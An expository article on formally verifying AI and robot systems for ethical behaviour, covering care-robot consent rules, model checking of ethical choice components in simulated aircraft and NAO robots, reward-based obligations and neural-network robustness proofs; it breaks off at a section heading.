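# Formal verification of parts of an AI system, and what partial proofs show about its ethics

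## What does a formal proof about a machine state?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system, or a formal description of one, has a precisely stated property. A proof covers every case the description allows, whereas testing covers only the cases chosen. Engineers have used such methods on flood barriers, telephone switches and spacecraft. Their use on ethical questions is more recent. Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that uphold the ethical values of the society around them. When Charisi, Dennis and colleagues surveyed the field in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), they found only two papers that had begun to apply formal verification to it.

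In a typical AI system, cameras and microphones feed a learned component, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. A planner chooses what to do, and motors or other software carry out the choice. Proofs about such systems are usually partial. They cover one component, one class of outputs or one property, under stated assumptions. The value of a partial proof depends on exactly what has been proved.

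### Specification, model and assumption

The rule that a care robot must not enter a resident's bedroom without consent is too ambiguous to prove as it stands. It leaves open whether a robot already in the room has to leave when the resident changes her mind, and whether consent from this morning still counts tonight. The specification, the precise statement of what the system must or must not do, has to be explicit about such points. One version requires consent to be in effect whenever the robot passes from the hall into the bedroom. A stricter version requires consent to be in effect the whole time the robot is in the bedroom. Each version is a property, a condition that any run of the system either meets or breaks.

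A proof also needs a model, a simplified description of the robot and its surroundings. This one includes only two facts: where the robot is (hall or bedroom) and whether the resident's consent stands. That gives four possible states. The resident may give or withdraw consent at any time. The robot may enter the bedroom only while consent stands, but it may leave at any time. Only one of these changes can happen at a time, so there are seven possible steps between the four states.

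Everything else is an assumption of the proof. Here the assumptions include that the robot's record of consent matches what the resident said, that the motors carry out their commands, and that she cannot change her mind at the instant the robot crosses the threshold.

Properties of this kind concern what happens over time, and logicians write them with temporal operators. "Always" (□) means now and at every later point. "Eventually" (◇) means now or at some later point. A third operator, "next" (○), refers to the step that follows. The two versions of the bedroom rule then become:

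- Entry rule: □((hall ∧ ○bedroom) → consent). Always, if the robot is in the hall now and in the bedroom at the next step, consent stands.
- Presence rule: □(bedroom → consent). Always, if the robot is in the bedroom, consent stands.

Both are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. An example is □((bedroom ∧ ¬consent) → ◇hall), which requires that if consent lapses while the robot is in the bedroom, the robot eventually returns to the hall. The formula sets no deadline, so a robot that stays for an hour and then leaves satisfies it.

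### Model checking and deduction

There are two main ways to prove such a formula. In model checking, a program automatically examines every possible execution of the model. For the bedroom robot, this is easy to do by hand. Only one of the seven steps leads from the hall into the bedroom, and it starts from a state in which consent is in force, so the entry rule holds. The presence rule fails, and a model checker would report the run that breaks it, in which the resident consents, the robot goes in, and the resident then withdraws her consent. The liveness property also fails, because the model allows the resident to give and withdraw consent forever without the robot getting a turn to move. An engineer who finds that absurd can add a fairness assumption that a robot able to leave will eventually do so. The liveness property can then be proved, but the proof depends on this additional assumption.

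Deduction works from statements instead of from a list of states. If the program issues the command to enter only when its memory holds a record of consent, and the memory holds that record only while the resident consents, then the program issues the command only while she consents. To prove deductively that a condition always holds, people usually show that it holds at the start and that no single step can break it. The argument works for any number of rooms and residents, whereas a list of states covering every number would be endless. But somebody has to find the argument. Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle, programs in which people write proofs, check each step for mistakes, but people still need to understand why the system works.

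The two methods work well together. A model checker can establish that the robot never enters without a record of consent, and a deductive argument can then add the premise that the record is true.

Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, applied model checking to a Care-O-bot, a commercially available domestic robot with an arm, a tray and a synthetic voice. The robot worked in a three-bedroom house with more than 50 sensors near Hatfield, England. Its high-level decisions were governed by 31 default rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do these things". The team translated the rules into a model and added a simulated resident who, in each hour from noon to nine in the evening, might watch television, change rooms, send the robot somewhere or do nothing. They then used the model checker SPIN to check four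 properties. One was that whenever the robot believes the resident has told it to go to the kitchen, it eventually believes it is in the kitchen. All four held. Three of the checks covered about 300,000 states each and the other about 576,000, and none took more than 18 seconds on a laptop.

A "belief" here is a value that the program stores, and it may be false. Webster and colleagues assumed that the sensors were completely accurate, so the stored values match what is true in the house. Without that assumption, the kitchen result covers only the robot's recorded location, which may differ from its actual one.

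The team point out that the result also depends on the simulated resident. They therefore recorded a real person living in the house for about four and a half days and rebuilt the model from the log. With 26 activities, the model grew to more than 1.1 million states. Real activities can overlap, such as taking medicine while eating. Once the team allowed for 133 combinations of activities, each check covered more than four million states, took over 14 minutes and used between five and six gigabytes of memory. The four properties held every time. Each revision made the proof more persuasive but required more computation, and the proof still relied on a few days of one person's activity.

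This growth is the method's persistent problem. Each yes-or-no fact added to a model can double the number of states, so ten such facts give 1,024 combinations and thirty give more than a billion. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) found that model checking was the most widely used approach for robots and warned that this "state explosion" can severely limit it. It cites a team that needed about ten gigabytes of memory to check each safety property of a domestic assistant.

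### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification is what the people concerned want. Charisi and colleagues also use "validation" for trials of the finished system in the setting where it will be used. Even a flawless proof is only verification, so a system can be proved to meet a specification that isn't what those people want.

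In the Care-O-bot study, for example, the robot was required to remind the resident to take her medicine at 5 p.m. The team checked a formula under which, whenever the time is 5 p.m., the robot eventually believes that the medicine is due. A robot that formed this belief at 8 p.m. and never spoke would satisfy the formula. Another of the 31 rules may well turn the belief into a spoken reminder, but the formula does not include that step. Webster and colleagues later write that the robot will always remind the person, which is more than they checked.

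Formal methods can help with validation up to a point, because they can expose rules that nobody could have wanted together. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, but forbids the call during those four minutes if the person does not assent. Another requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose the robot finds a resident on the floor who refuses help, and a smoke alarm sounds one minute later. The smoke rule then requires a call within three minutes of finding the resident, while the fall rule forbids one until four minutes have passed. A model checker finds this conflict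 automatically.

The same paper suggests cutting the ban to one minute, which removes the clash. But a model checker cannot compute whether a refusal should be respected for one minute, for ten, or not at all once there is smoke in the house. Calinescu and colleagues want developers to settle such conflicts with the people who have a stake in the rules. Choosing assent as a stand-in for the resident's autonomy is the same kind of judgement.

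### Ethical by design and ethical by reasoning

The bedroom robot obeys an ethical rule without reasoning about ethics. The philosopher James Moor drew the distinction that most of the field still uses. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* starts with ethical impact agents, machines whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, such as a cash machine that has to pay out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about a situation, decide what to do, and find a reasonable solution when principles conflict. Moor says they act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and adult humans are the standard example. An earlier version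 of the essay, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), adds that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be only a matter of degree.

The bedroom robot with its fixed rule is an implicit agent. Suppose instead that it has a program that compares the resident's privacy with her safety, and that it detects a fall behind the bedroom door, calls out and gets no answer. This robot is an explicit agent in Moor's sense, and the entry rule is no longer the right thing to prove, because the robot should sometimes go in.

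In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) argue that verification can guarantee that an implicit agent never behaves in certain ways. For an explicit agent, they argue, that is no longer feasible, but one can guarantee that the machine always takes certain considerations into account before it acts. They also object that Moor's test requires inspecting the machine's internal logic, which is often too opaque. They would instead count a machine as explicit if the best available theory of its behaviour identifies certain actions as ethical and partly predicts that the machine will choose them, but nobody can guarantee that it always will.

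On that definition, a complete proof of good behaviour turns an explicit agent into an implicit one. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues accept this, and would call a robotic floor cleaner implicitly ethical if someone could lay out its every computation and show that it never pushes a toddler down the stairs. This seems to tie ethical reasoning too closely to unpredictability. A program that ranks its options by written principles, as in ethical plan selection, compares them on ethical grounds whether or not somebody has worked out beforehand how every comparison will end. It matters more for proof whether a system has an identifiable ethical component, a part that compares the available options by explicit ethical rules and selects or rejects them, because such a component gives theorems a definite subject.

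### The position of Charisi and colleagues

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* came out of a week-long 2016 seminar of philosophers and engineers at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. The paper says that if a system acts by following mathematically specified rules, one can potentially verify its high-level behaviour. But it also says that fully formal verification is "likely to be unrealistic for complete, complex systems".

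One difficulty was the presence of non-symbolic components. A neural network that detects whether a person is lying on the floor stores what it has learned as numerical weights. It contains no sentence such as "there is a person on the floor" that could be used in a proof, so verification of the kind described above would first need a symbolic representation of what the network has learned. Charisi and colleagues expected the most trouble where a system learns new ethical principles or preferences. But they note that most real-world systems use learned methods at least for sensing and movement, so even a robot whose ethical rules are all written down probably gets its facts from a learned component.

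The other reason was practical complexity, and the growing Care-O-bot model is a mild example. More memory or a coarser model can reduce this problem, with some drawbacks, but neither removes the first obstacle, because neither defines a person in distress in terms of camera pixels.

They wrote that it is still possible to verify parts of a system under particular circumstances, and to prove things about its core parts and its outputs, so formal verification "can provide some evidence". A core part might be the rule-based program that makes the decisions. Outputs can be verified even when the part that produces them cannot. For example, a small program between a robot's planner and its motors could block any command to enter the bedroom unless there is a record of consent. One can then prove that no such command reaches the motors without that record, however the planner came to its decision,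 even if the planner is a neural network.

The paper does not quantify "some". It leaves regulators, manufacturers or users to decide how much confidence they need, provided they are told clearly how far the verification and validation went. It also recommends testing alongside proof, because tests are less exhaustive but can cover many more scenarios, and are likely to be crucial where real devices interact with the real world. A proof and such other evidence are weighed together in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

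### What the claim "this system acts ethically" depends on

To weigh a proof as evidence of ethical behaviour, we need to know which part of that behaviour it concerns. The claim that a system acts ethically on some occasion depends on at least five narrower claims. All of them must be true, so proving one is not enough. The bedroom robot, standing in the hall after the resident has fallen behind the closed door, illustrates each claim.

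1. The rules are right. A rule that forbids entry without consent, with no exception for a resident who is unconscious, would leave her on the floor.
2. The ethical component applies the rules. Given the rules and the facts it has received, the component selects an option that the rules permit or prefer. This is the claim closest to what model checkers and proof assistants can establish.
3. The facts it receives are true. If the speech recogniser turns the resident's "no" into "go", the component can apply its rule perfectly and still send the robot in against her wishes.
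4. An acceptable option is available. A robot that cannot call anyone has only the choice between staying out and intruding, and the best rules in the world will then select the less bad of the two. Calinescu and colleagues make the related point that if a robot can tell when a patient is unwell, the duty of care means that it should also have some way to get help.
5. The system carries out the chosen action. The robot may decide correctly to go in and then jam against the door. In the Care-O-bot model, a command to lower the tray simply counts as the tray having gone down.

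## What can be proved about the component that makes ethical choices?

Proofs have come closest to settling one of the five claims, that the ethical component applies its rules correctly. This component can be small and kept separate from the rest of the system. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists who worked together at the University of Liverpool, did much of the early work with colleagues. They proved that the decision program of a simulated aircraft, and later that of a walking robot, never picks an option when its own rules rank another one higher.

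### Why a separate component is easier to verify

Robot software usually has layers. One layer sets goals, such as fetching a drink. Another breaks each goal into tasks, such as walking to the fridge, and the lowest turns tasks into movements. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues add an ethical layer between the task layer and the movement layer. It receives the tasks the robot could do next, compares them and passes one on.

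A component in that position handles a short list of facts, such as "the human is close to danger" or "task 1 keeps the human further from danger than task 2", and never camera images or motor currents. The list has a limited number of combinations, so a model checker can supply every one and examine what the component does. This covers true facts, false facts and even combinations that could never occur, so nobody has to model the world that produced the facts. In the Care-O-bot study, by contrast, the result depended on a simulated resident.

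What can be proved also depends on the form of the rules. A component that adds weighted distances into a single score can produce far more values than a model checker can list. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, verified a robot that worked this way only after converting its scores into logical comparisons.

The later components are BDI agents, programs organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are stored values, as in the Care-O-bot, desires are long-term goals, and intentions are the goals the agent is currently pursuing. The program consists of rules of the form "if the agent believes this, do that", so an engineer can see from them why the agent made a choice, and a formula can refer directly to what it believed at the time. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing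 in an unpredictable world, but they write that one can show that it acts for the right reasons.

### Ranking plans by the concerns they violate

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied this approach to unmanned aircraft in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016). The same four researchers had already set out the method in a shorter paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, which describes a prototype called Ethan whose reasoning is simple enough to follow by hand.

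Ethan treats normal flight as ethical by default. The aircraft follows ordinary plans, which the team assume engineers have already verified against the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots must obey. Ethical reasoning starts only when no ordinary plan applies or when the aircraft has tried one that isn't working. The agent then requests new options from a separate planner, which returns several plans and labels each with the ethical concerns it risks violating.

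The four general concerns, from most to least serious, are harm to people, harm to animals, damage to the aircraft itself and damage to property. For each phase of flight, these become concrete concerns with numerical ranks, where a higher number means a more serious violation. The ranked list is the ethical policy, which the designers write and the agent cannot change.

The agent compares plans two at a time. If S(p) is the set of concerns that plan p would violate, p is more ethical than q (written p ≻ q) in either of two cases:

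- S(q) contains a concern that outranks everything in S(p).
- At some rank, S(p) has fewer concerns than S(q), and for every more serious concern in S(p) there is one of the same rank in S(q).

If neither plan beats the other, they count as equally ethical. The version in Dennis's lecture slides, *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, is easier to use. It leaves out the concerns that both plans violate and compares the worst of those that remain.

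The ordering works like alphabetical order, in which later letters matter only when the earlier ones are the same, so no number of minor violations can outweigh a single graver one. Under this rule, a plan either violates a concern or it doesn't, so a remote risk of hitting a building counts the same as a near certainty.

### An aircraft low on fuel

In one scenario the aircraft runs low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. The planner offers three sites.

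| Landing site | Concerns the plan would violate, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), collision with objects on the ground (3), breach of the 500-foot low-flying rule (2), damage to the aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | Collision with people (5), breach of the low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), breach of the low-flying rule (2) |

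Landing in the field with people violates a concern of rank 5, which is higher than any concern the other two options violate, so the agent ranks that option last. The road and the field with power lines both violate the concerns of ranks 4 and 2. Once those cancel out, the road has no violations left, but the field with power lines still involves a collision with objects and damage to the aircraft, so the agent lands on the road.

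If the road were blocked, the agent would choose the power lines over the field with people, although the power-line plan violates four concerns and the field plan violates only two. Many people would agree with that choice. But it follows from the ranks alone, so the agent would make the same choice if the field were large and held only one person, at its far edge.

### "To the best of its beliefs"

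The theorem of the 2016 paper is that the agent executes, "to the best of its beliefs", the most ethical plan available. In symbols it amounts to this:

□(selected(p) → there is no available q with q ≻ p)

According to Dennis's slides, the team checked the aircraft in three ways. First, they left the plans anonymous and tried every combination of violated concerns. With four concerns, there are 16 combinations for one plan and 256 for a pair. Second, they fixed the plans and varied which were available, confirming that the aircraft lands on a road only if no field is available. (The consequences in this version evidently differ from those in the table.) Third, they varied whether each plan succeeded when tried.

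The earlier paper reports a check of that last type in detail. An unknown aircraft approaches head-on, and the unmanned aircraft turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner offers three alternatives. Turning left breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2). Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft (4). An emergency landing risks that too, and also a collision with objects on the ground (3) and a breach of the low-flying rule (2). The team let the intruder appear or vanish at any point and proved four formulas, one for each concern. For the gravest, the formula is:

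□(B concern(aircraft collision) → B others_violate(aircraft collision))

One proved property is that whenever the agent selects a plan that it believes risks a collision with an aircraft, it believes every other untried plan risks one too. Each proof examined 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds.

These four formulas are weaker than the theorem. Suppose the left turn has failed and a faulty agent chooses the emergency landing over the return to base, committing two extra violations without any benefit. All four formulas still hold, because returning to base violates a concern at least as serious as any that the landing violates. Further formulas are therefore needed to prove that the agent always picks the most ethical option, and Dennis and colleagues note that formulas of the same kind can do this.

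The theorem covers only what the agent believes, and the agent believes whatever labels the planner attaches. If the planner labels a road as empty when a school bus is on it, the agent lands on the road and the theorem still holds. The theorem also covers only "available" plans, so a safe airstrip that the planner overlooked is never considered. The prototype used stand-ins for the planners, with plans and labels written by hand for each scenario, so the experiment did not test either problem.

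The proof also takes the policy as given. In another scenario, the unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing ahead, a member of staff is standing to the right, and there are only runway lights to the left. In the text, a collision with the manned aircraft has rank 4 and damage to the unmanned aircraft has rank 1, and the agent turns left. In the printed program listing, these ranks are reversed. Applying the comparison rule to that listing would send the aircraft straight ahead into the manned aircraft, because that plan violates only a concern of rank 1. The error is presumably only in the printed listing, because the paper reports a left turn. But if the real program contained the same error, a model checker comparing the agent's choices with the reversed policy would find nothing wrong.

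### Asimov's laws as a test code

Ethan ran in a special-purpose language and did not fly a real aircraft. Bremner, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues wanted to verify such a component in a working robot programmed in Python, a language that roboticists commonly use. Their test, published in 2019, used two NAO robots, which are small humanoids, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One robot stood in for a human. The other, the ethical robot, had to choose where to walk. There were two objects at the far side of the arena, and the team designated one as dangerous.

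About once a second, the ethical robot extends the "human's" line of travel to predict where the human is going, then simulates what would happen if the robot walked to each candidate location. If every candidate leaves the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points at which the robot could step into the human's path. The decision component compares the simulated results and selects a task.

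The team used the three laws of robotics from a science-fiction story by Isaac Asimov as a code of ethics to test. A robot must not harm a human or allow one to come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless that conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two. Bremner and colleagues don't recommend the laws, and mention that they give no way to decide whom to save when two people are in danger. The team added two tie-breakers. When the human is close to danger, the robot prefers the shorter walk, to reduce the risk of falling over. Otherwise it prefers the interception point where it can wait longest, to allow for errors in its predictions.

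Each law has its own comparison. The expression t₁ ≺hd t₂ means that task 1 is preferable to task 2 as regards danger to the human. The comparisons ≺ro and ≺rd do the same for the robot's orders and for danger to the robot. Two tasks tie if both are good enough. In most of the experiments, for instance, any two tasks that kept the human more than 1.5 metres from the dangerous object counted as equal. The overall preference, written here as t₁ ▷ t₂, applies the comparisons in order:

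1. t₁ ≺hd t₂, or
2. they tie on human danger, and t₁ ≺ro t₂, or
3. they tie on human danger and orders, and t₁ ≺rd t₂, or
4. they tie on all three, and the tie-breaker favours t₁.

The component selects a task if it is preferable to every other task on the list.

### The three formulas

The team automatically translated the component into a form that AJPF, a model checker for agent programs, could examine. They replaced the rest of the robot with a program that returns arbitrary answers to the component's queries. When the query is which of two tasks is safer for the human, for example, the model checker tries all three possible answers (task 1, task 2 or neither), so it needs no actual distances.

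In the formulas, B again marks a belief of the agent, and P marks a result that the surrounding Python code has calculated.

- Human safety: □(B current(t₁) → ¬P(t₂ ≺hd t₁)). Always, if task 1 is the current task, task 2 is not safer for the human.
- Obedience: □((B current(t₁) ∧ P(t₂ ≺ro t₁)) → P(t₁ ≺hd t₂)). Always, if the robot has chosen task 1 although task 2 follows its orders better, task 1 is safer for the human.
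- Self-preservation: □((B current(t₁) ∧ P(t₂ ≺rd t₁)) → (P(t₁ ≺ro t₂) ∨ P(t₁ ≺hd t₂))). Always, if the robot has chosen task 1 although task 2 is safer for the robot, task 1 either follows its orders better or is safer for the human.

These versions match Bremner and colleagues' verbal explanation, but their printed formulas for human safety and self-preservation do not. The printed human-safety formula would forbid the robot from choosing a task that is safer for the human. The printed self-preservation formula applies only when the robot has chosen one task although another is safer for the human. A correct component never does that, so the formula would hold whether or not the robot protected itself. Dennis's later slides, *Evaluating Machine Ethics*, give the self-preservation formula in the form used here.

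The results for the three formulas, on a desktop computer, were as follows.

| Candidate tasks | Assumption about preferences | States | Time for each formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three | None | Unknown | The team stopped the run after a week |
| Three | Transitive | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Two tasks form one pair. For that pair, each of the three laws has three possible answers and the tie-breaker has two, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, which makes 54³ = 157,464 combinations, not counting the reasoning steps the model checker must then follow.

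The model checker never examined a case with five tasks, although the robot compared five in Bremner and colleagues' own interception experiments (the two objects and the three interception points). They argue that three tasks are enough because the planner adds three.

A short deductive argument fills most of this gap. If the component has selected task x, then x ▷ y for every other task y. In each of the four cases in the definition of ▷, either x is safer for the human than y or the two tie. So y is never safer for the human than x, provided that two tasks can't each be safer than the other. This argument holds for any number of tasks, and similar arguments work for the other two laws. However, the deduction is about the rule as written on paper, and the model checker examined a translation of the program, so a programming mistake that affected only lists of five tasks could go undetected.

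The model checker also did not examine the Python code itself. For full assurance, Bremner and colleagues recommend building one that works on Python directly.

### Why the component might choose nothing

A component that never selected any task would satisfy all three formulas, because each begins "if task 1 is the current task". They are safety properties. The team therefore also tried to prove a liveness property, that the component eventually selects something:

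◇(B current(t₁) ∨ B current(t₂) ∨ B current(t₃))

The attempt failed quickly. The model checker tried arbitrary answers, including some that form a cycle, in which task 1 is preferable to task 2, task 2 to task 3, and task 3 to task 1. The component looks for a task that is preferable to all the others, but each task in the cycle is less preferable than another, so the component selects none.

The team added two assumptions that together exclude the cycle. The first is that the preferences are transitive, meaning that if t₁ is preferable to t₂ and t₂ to t₃, then t₁ is also preferable to t₃. The second is that no two tasks are each preferable to the other. With these assumptions, the liveness property held for three tasks, and the verification took about three days of computation.

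The reason can also be shown without a computer. Suppose a search starts at any task and switches to another whenever the other is preferred. Because the preferences are transitive, the search never returns to a task it has left. The list is finite, so the search ends at a task that no other task beats. The tie-breaker always decides between two tasks, so this one beats all the rest. With three tasks, transitivity is also necessary, since the preferences can violate it only by forming a cycle. With four tasks it is not necessary, because one task could beat three others that form a cycle, and the component would still select it.

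If one task leaves the human further from danger than a second, and the second further than a third, the first also leaves the human further than the third. Bremner and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to prove informally that the program's preferences between tasks are transitive. But transitivity depends on exactly how the program treats near-ties, as an invented example shows.

| Task | Human's distance from danger | Robot's distance from its ordered destination |
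|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m | 1 m |
| 2 | 1.4 m | 2 m |
| 3 | 1.8 m | 3 m |

Under the team's rule, with a threshold of 1.5 metres, only task 3 is safe enough for the human, so the component selects it. Suppose a programmer instead treats two tasks as tied on human safety whenever their distances differ by less than half a metre. Tasks 1 and 2 then tie, and task 1 wins because it follows the robot's orders better. Task 2 beats task 3 in the same way. But tasks 1 and 3 differ by 0.8 metres, so task 3 beats task 1 on human safety. The preferences form a cycle, so the robot selects no task, even though it could have protected the human.

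Each of the two tie rules looks reasonable by itself. The failed proof is therefore useful evidence, because it showed the team which condition they had to establish about the rest of the program.

### Learned behaviour and degrees of harm

All these proofs concern rules that somebody wrote. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. The result is also called a policy, but unlike Ethan's, it is a mapping from situations to actions and contains no list of ethical concerns.

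Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can be used to state what such an agent should do. It adds an operator O, so that O(wait) means that the agent ought to wait, and an action is permitted if the agent has no obligation to refrain from it. Obligation can be connected to learning by defining it in terms of reward, so that the agent ought to do whatever all its best options have in common. A verifier can then check which obligations a reward scheme creates and whether the learned policy fulfils them.

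Suppose the bedroom robot earns 10 points for delivering medicine and loses 4 for entering without consent. If it knocks and waits, the resident agrees half the time, so waiting is worth 5 points on average. Walking straight in is worth 6, so the robot ought to walk in, which is the opposite of what its designers wanted. If the penalty is 6 points, walking in is worth only 4 and the robot ought to wait. But that conclusion depends on the world model. If the resident in fact agrees only three times in ten, waiting is worth 3 points and the robot ought to walk in again. Ethan's proof needed no such probabilities, because it took the planner's labels as given.

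Researchers mostly study learned agents of this type in small artificial settings. Dennis's later slides list two 2022 works among their abstract and game-based examples: Emery Neufeld's *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, and *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, by Neufeld and three colleagues.

Ethan is also limited because it ignores how serious or likely a violation is. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) lists how far to record severity and uncertainty as one of the field's unsolved problems. Fuzzy logic can represent degrees because it lets a statement be true to any extent between 0 and 1. A fuzzy Petri net is a diagram of fuzzy rules in which markers carry degrees of truth from one statement to the next. If "the harm is severe" is true to degree 0.8 and "the harm is likely"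 to degree 0.6, a rule that needs both usually takes the smaller value, 0.6. If the designers give the rule a confidence of 0.9, its conclusion, "the risk is high", is true to degree 0.54 (0.6 × 0.9).

Because such a diagram is finite, a program can search it for rules that can never apply, circular rules and inputs that lead to contradictory advice. These checks catch mistakes in a set of rules, but they don't show that 0.8 was the right figure for the severity of the harm. A component that works with degrees depends on many more such figures being right than one that only checks whether a plan violates a concern.

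### Properties without a common standard

Results like these are difficult to compare because, as Dennis points out in the same slides, machine ethics has few standard examples, no widely accepted benchmarks and no agreed list of properties that a system should have. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe two broad categories of property from their own work and challenge the field to be more systematic. Dennis's slides, which cite that paper, distinguish checks that the decision procedure is implemented correctly from checks on particular scenarios. The formulas for Asimov's laws check the procedure, while the result that the aircraft lands on a road only if no field is available comes from checking a scenario.

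Scenario checks can reveal problems even when the procedure is correct, but only in scenarios that somebody has thought of. In Dennis's example, such a check reveals that a smart home's rules stop it from evacuating people during a fire.

Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues report in *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop* on a meeting held in Singapore in January 2026, at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They accepted 11 of 23 submissions, and formal specification and verification of ethical reasoning was one of the main themes. In an invited talk, Elizaveta Tennant argued that learning alone is not enough for machine morality, since a system may imitate good behaviour without understanding what is at stake. She proposed combining reinforcement learning with formal rules, so that agents based on language models learn moral goals while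 verifiable methods constrain what they do.

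## What can be proved about neural networks and other learned components?

An ethical component usually gets its facts from a neural network. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, although it has no written rules to inspect. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and computes another list, such as a score for each label. People can prove theorems about such a function without knowing what any of its weights mean.

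### Theorems about a region of inputs

Most theorems about networks have the same form. If f is the network, X a region of possible inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs, the theorem is:

For every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

In a robustness proof, X usually contains every image that differs from one photograph by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and Y contains the outputs that give the correct label the highest score. Charisi and colleagues thought that verification would first need a symbolic representation of what the network has learned. A robustness theorem avoids this by covering only the images closest to a photograph that somebody has labelled, so it doesn't need a definition of a fallen person.

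The simplest way to prove such a theorem is to work out the smallest and largest values that each part of the network can produce. Suppose a fall detector receives two numbers, x₁ for how low a body is and x₂ for how much it is moving. The detector has a single rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the detector reports a fall if the result is positive.

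The sensors give readings of 0.5 and 0.2, and each may be wrong by up to 0.1, so x₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3]. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the unit's output lies in [0.1, 0.5]. Because the output is always positive, the detector reports a fall for all of the infinitely many readings in the region.

Now suppose the detector has a second unit, and its score is max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ − 2x₂). For the same readings, x₁ − 2x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.4, so the second unit's output lies in [0, 0.4]. Subtracting this interval from the first unit's gives a score between 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. This range includes both positive and negative numbers, so it doesn't show whether the detector always reports a fall.

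The interval is too wide because the calculation forgets that both units receive the same readings. A score of −0.3 would require x₁ to be 0.4 in one unit and 0.6 in the other. There are two common remedies:

- Split into cases. If x₁ − 2x₂ is negative, the second unit gives zero and the score is x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.1. Otherwise the score is (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − 2x₂) = x₂, which is also at least 0.1. The score is positive in both cases, and 0.1 is its exact minimum.
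- Replace the second unit with a straight line that is never below it. For inputs between −0.2 and 0.4, the line ⅔(x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.2) does this. The score is then at least ⅓x₁ + ⅓x₂ − 0.133, which is never less than 0.033. This also proves that the score is positive, with a less exact minimum but without any cases.

Splitting always gives an exact answer eventually, but the number of cases can double with each unit whose sign is uncertain, much like the number of states in model checking.

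### Why exact verification is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample, an input in the stated region that produces a forbidden output, is NP-complete. The problem belongs to NP, the class of problems whose positive answers are quick to check, because running the network on a counterexample quickly confirms it. NP-complete means that the problem is also at least as hard as any other in NP. No known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists suspect that none exists.

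The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". If a, b and c are the values of A, B and C, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))) outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. The network has one such unit for each clause and subtracts all their outputs from 1. The result, y₁, reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

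An input of 0.5 would be neither true nor false, so the network also needs to detect such values. The expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A second output, y₂, is the sum of this expression over all the inputs, so it is zero only if every input is 0 or 1. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 is therefore a solution to the puzzle. This means that a fast method for verifying every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and 3-SAT was already known to be NP-complete.

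This version of the construction follows a set of test problems described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The set contains 100 puzzles with up to 100 variables each, and four programs solved them all. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many individual cases are much easier.

Katz and colleagues' own program, Reluplex, takes advantage of this. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that Reluplex temporarily allows a mismatch between a ReLU's input and output, repairs mismatches as it goes, and splits into cases only when it has to. Its main test was ACAS Xu, a prototype system that uses 45 networks with 300 units each to advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. In 2017 some of the checks took days and a few never finished. In 2026 three programs completed all 186 checks in the competition's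 version, with a limit of 116 seconds per check.

### What the programs can now verify

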